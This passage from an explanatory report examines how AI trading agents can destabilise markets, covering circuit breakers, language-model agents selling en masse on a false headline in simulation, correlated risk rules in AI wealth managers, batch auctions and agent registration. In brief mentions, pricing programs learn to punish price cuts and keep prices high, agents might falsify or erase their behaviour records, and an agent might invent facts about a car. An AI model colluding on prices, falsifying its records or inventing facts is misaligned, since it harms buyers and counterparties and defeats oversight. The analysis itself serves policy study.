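The two sets of results may both be right. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. Once trading resumed after the first halt, every investor could see that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The US rules of 1997 had the same two features, and the Working Group reports a belief that these may have added to the selling after the first halt. The present US thresholds are six and seven points apart, and the one that ends the day, at 20 percent, has never been triggered. A model described by MIT Sloan still gives some reason for caution, because in it a circuit breaker lowers prices generally and volatility rises sharply near the threshold.

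Traders in China knew where the thresholds were, just as traders in 1987 knew roughly when the portfolio insurers would have to sell. A rule with a known threshold gives traders one more thing to predict, and a program can recalculate how far the price is from the threshold every time the price changes.

### Language-model traders that stay inside the band

Selling by AI agents can also get past the limits on single shares. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline claiming that the company was under investigation. Depending on the model, they sold in 77 to 100 percent of cases, and nearly always sold everything. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market of hundreds of agents that behaved this way, each making a decision every four minutes. With 400 agents, the false headline lowered the price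 by about 9.6 percent, though the true value of the share hadn't changed.

Adding the US rule for single shares didn't pause trading in any of 300 runs. The rule's price band follows the average price over the last five minutes, so a fall that takes several minutes lowers the band too. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average is then $96.80 and the lower edge of a 5 percent band is $91.96, so the share has lost 8 percent but is still just inside the band.

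Two simpler controls worked much better. One froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without consulting the language model, and reduced the fall after the headline to 1.1 percent. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent. Like the price floors in booksellers' repricing tools, both work regardless of what the agent has concluded. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss, which sold the agent's shares at the same 3 percent loss instead of stopping its trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales triggered other agents' stop-losses. The stop-loss is a cruder form of the rule the portfolio insurers followed.

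A drawback of the freeze is that it also stopped one model's agents 2.4 times in an ordinary hour. The simulated market was also thin, so selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 percent. In a market five times as deep, a crash required 1,500 agents. That is about 1 percent of the more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents that Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same share and use the same model.

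Timing mattered more than the choice of model. With 200 agents, mixing the three models hardly changed how often the headline caused a crash. But when 400 agents each had their own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the share of runs that crashed fell from 100 to 13 percent. With 600 agents, it was 97 percent.

### Automated wealth managers that sell on the same day

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that manage people's savings. Its model has 20 shares, with price movements drawn from American data for 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent built on a language model from one of a few companies. The agent forms views about which shares will do well and adjusts the portfolio when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves. Separately, automatic risk rules run every day.

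Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which limits the usual size of a portfolio's price swings over a year. For a client with 60 percent in shares, for example, the limit is 12 percent. If the market's volatility doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the portfolio's rises from 12 to 24 percent, and the agent cuts the client's shares from 60 to 30 percent of the portfolio. Another 30 percent of the agents halve the client's shares after a loss of 15 percent.

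Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When agents managed 5 percent of the market, the drop was about 1.4 percent. This was roughly one and a half to two times the drop that an older kind of automated adviser with identical views would have caused, because the older kind reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days.

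| Change to the agents | Effect on these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | No change |
| More personal advice | 3 to 6% larger |
| Spreading each sale over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping agents' trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The first row is surprising because the agents' views are very similar. In September 2026 one company's chatbot accounted for about 80 percent of chatbot use worldwide, and different companies' models also tend to agree. Kohli calculates that the views of millions of clients would be about as varied as those of two independent investors. With any number of equally popular models, they would still be only as varied as those of 3.5 independent investors.

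But these views are mostly about which shares to hold. The index hardly moves if every agent buys Apple and sells Ford, or if half do the opposite and the trades cancel out. The risk rules are different because they make agents sell everything at once, and every agent sees the same volatility on the same day. If clients have different limits, some sell at 20 percent volatility and others at 25 or 30. Spreading out sales helps more with the rule that reacts to losses, because a slower sale lowers the price less and so triggers fewer of the other clients' limits.

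Kohli's loop gain means the same as in the 1987 example, but it is small here. It reached only 0.06 even in a version designed to make feedback strong. The falls come mostly from agents selling at the same time, and much less from reactions to each other's sales.

Variety among models does help if one of them goes wrong. When Kohli made the dominant provider's model wrongly pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05 percent. The same error in the model of one of ten equal providers lowered the market by 0.19 percent. When all the models misread the news together, as Wang and Saxena's three did with the headline, the number of providers made no difference.

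These measures address shared loss, and in the simulation they did clients no measurable harm. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10 percent of the market deepened a fall of about 40 percent by 8.6 percentage points without the three measures and by 2.5 points with them. But the simulated market has no traders who predict what the agents will do. If the agents took five days to sell, real traders could use that time to sell ahead of them. Agents that expected a cap might also rush to sell before it applied, as investors in China may have done. The true benefit is therefore probably smaller than 63 percent.

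### Frequent batch auctions

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, which rewards speed. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $50.02, and news then raises their value to $50.10. The first trader to accept the offer gains 8 cents a share, unless the dealer cancels it first. A lead of a thousandth of a second is enough, so trading firms spend heavily to get one.

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as if they had arrived together, and trades them at a single price. The dealer usually has time to cancel. If the dealer doesn't cancel in time, the traders who saw the news have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $50.10 and gives the dealer most of the gain. Being a thousandth of a second faster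 helps only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second of the interval, which happens 1 percent of the time.

When trades happen only in auctions, people wait slightly longer to trade, and there is no new price between auctions. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) describes the drawback as some loss of continuity in how the market finds prices. Exchanges already use single auctions to open trading and to restart it after a halt. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds all day until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In Europe, Cboe runs very short auctions alongside continuous trading, so firms there still have a reason to be fast.

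Batch auctions address the losses firms share when they all pay for speed and none gains a lead. They should also reduce losses for other traders, because dealers who expect to lose money to faster traders charge everyone else more. They would do little about a crash, because if 400 agents sell within four minutes, it hardly matters whether the exchange sorts their orders by the microsecond or by the second.

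The same idea could help outside finance. A platform could hold all replies to a shopping agent for ten seconds and then show them together. This would remove the advantage that fast sellers had in *Magentic Marketplace*, though agents might still favour the first offer on the list. Making sellers change their prices at the same moment would also undo the effect Brown and MacKay described, where one seller's faster program raises both sellers' prices. In the earlier example, prices would fall back from $57.39 and $51.52 to $48.

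It wouldn't stop programs that have learned to punish price cuts, because they can do that in the next round. Circuit breakers and price bands don't help either. If two programs hold their prices at $1.78 when competition would bring them down to $1.47, the prices don't move, so they don't trigger either rule. The buyers' loss is then a matter for competition law, which mostly requires an agreement.

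### Market rules as a layer of alignment

"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to behave as people want, and most work on it tries to change the system. Drawing on the race for speed, Inverso and colleagues argue that alignment in a market also depends on the rules for matching orders, because agents that learn will adopt whatever behavior those rules reward. If a venue rewards speed or well-timed delay, even well-designed agents will race or stall.

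One proposal is to write a market's rules in a formal language, so that people can prove properties of the rules before any agent trades. Some properties follow from the rules alone, such as better offers always trading first. Properties that also depend on how agents respond to the rules, such as whether sniping is profitable, are much harder to prove.

The paper argues for its position without testing it, but several of the cases above support its main claim. Whether the same simulated agents crashed a market depended on whether a loss limit stopped them or sold their shares. The Chinese circuit breaker shows that a formal description might achieve little by itself. The breaker followed its rules exactly on both days, and the trouble came from how people responded to those rules.

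### Registering agents and keeping records

Hadfield and Koh consider what legal rules people would need to trade safely with other people's AI agents. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. Firms already have to register to sue and be sued, which is part of why others are willing to sign contracts with them.

This would mainly help people on the other side of a deal, such as a used-car buyer who needs to know whom to sue if an agent invents facts about the car. It could also make principals more careful with their instructions. But courts seldom hold people responsible for what they couldn't have foreseen, and a principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority they gave. It is hard to say what lies outside the authority of an agent told to go and make $1 million. Hadfield and Koh suggest instead treating agents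 somewhat like companies, with their own assets that a court could seize.

Registration would do less about the losses in most of the cases so far. Everyone could see which booksellers were asking millions for a book about flies. In 2010, the futures exchange's records already identified the accounts behind every trade, but the authorities didn't accuse Sarao until 2015. When several principals' agents harm each other by following reasonable instructions, knowing who the principals are doesn't settle who was at fault.

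Hadfield and Koh also discuss keeping records of agents' behaviour so that others can avoid those that break agreements. They see several difficulties. One accident on a permanent record might be enough to exclude an agent. Customers might mostly use the few agents with long, good records, which would make it harder for new ones to start. Agents might also erase or falsify their records, or their owners might sell them.

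Records also support cooperation that harms others. A record helps a buyer by showing that a seller's agent delivers what it promises. It could help two sellers just as much by showing that each other's agents always match a price cut and never start one, and their customers would then pay higher prices.
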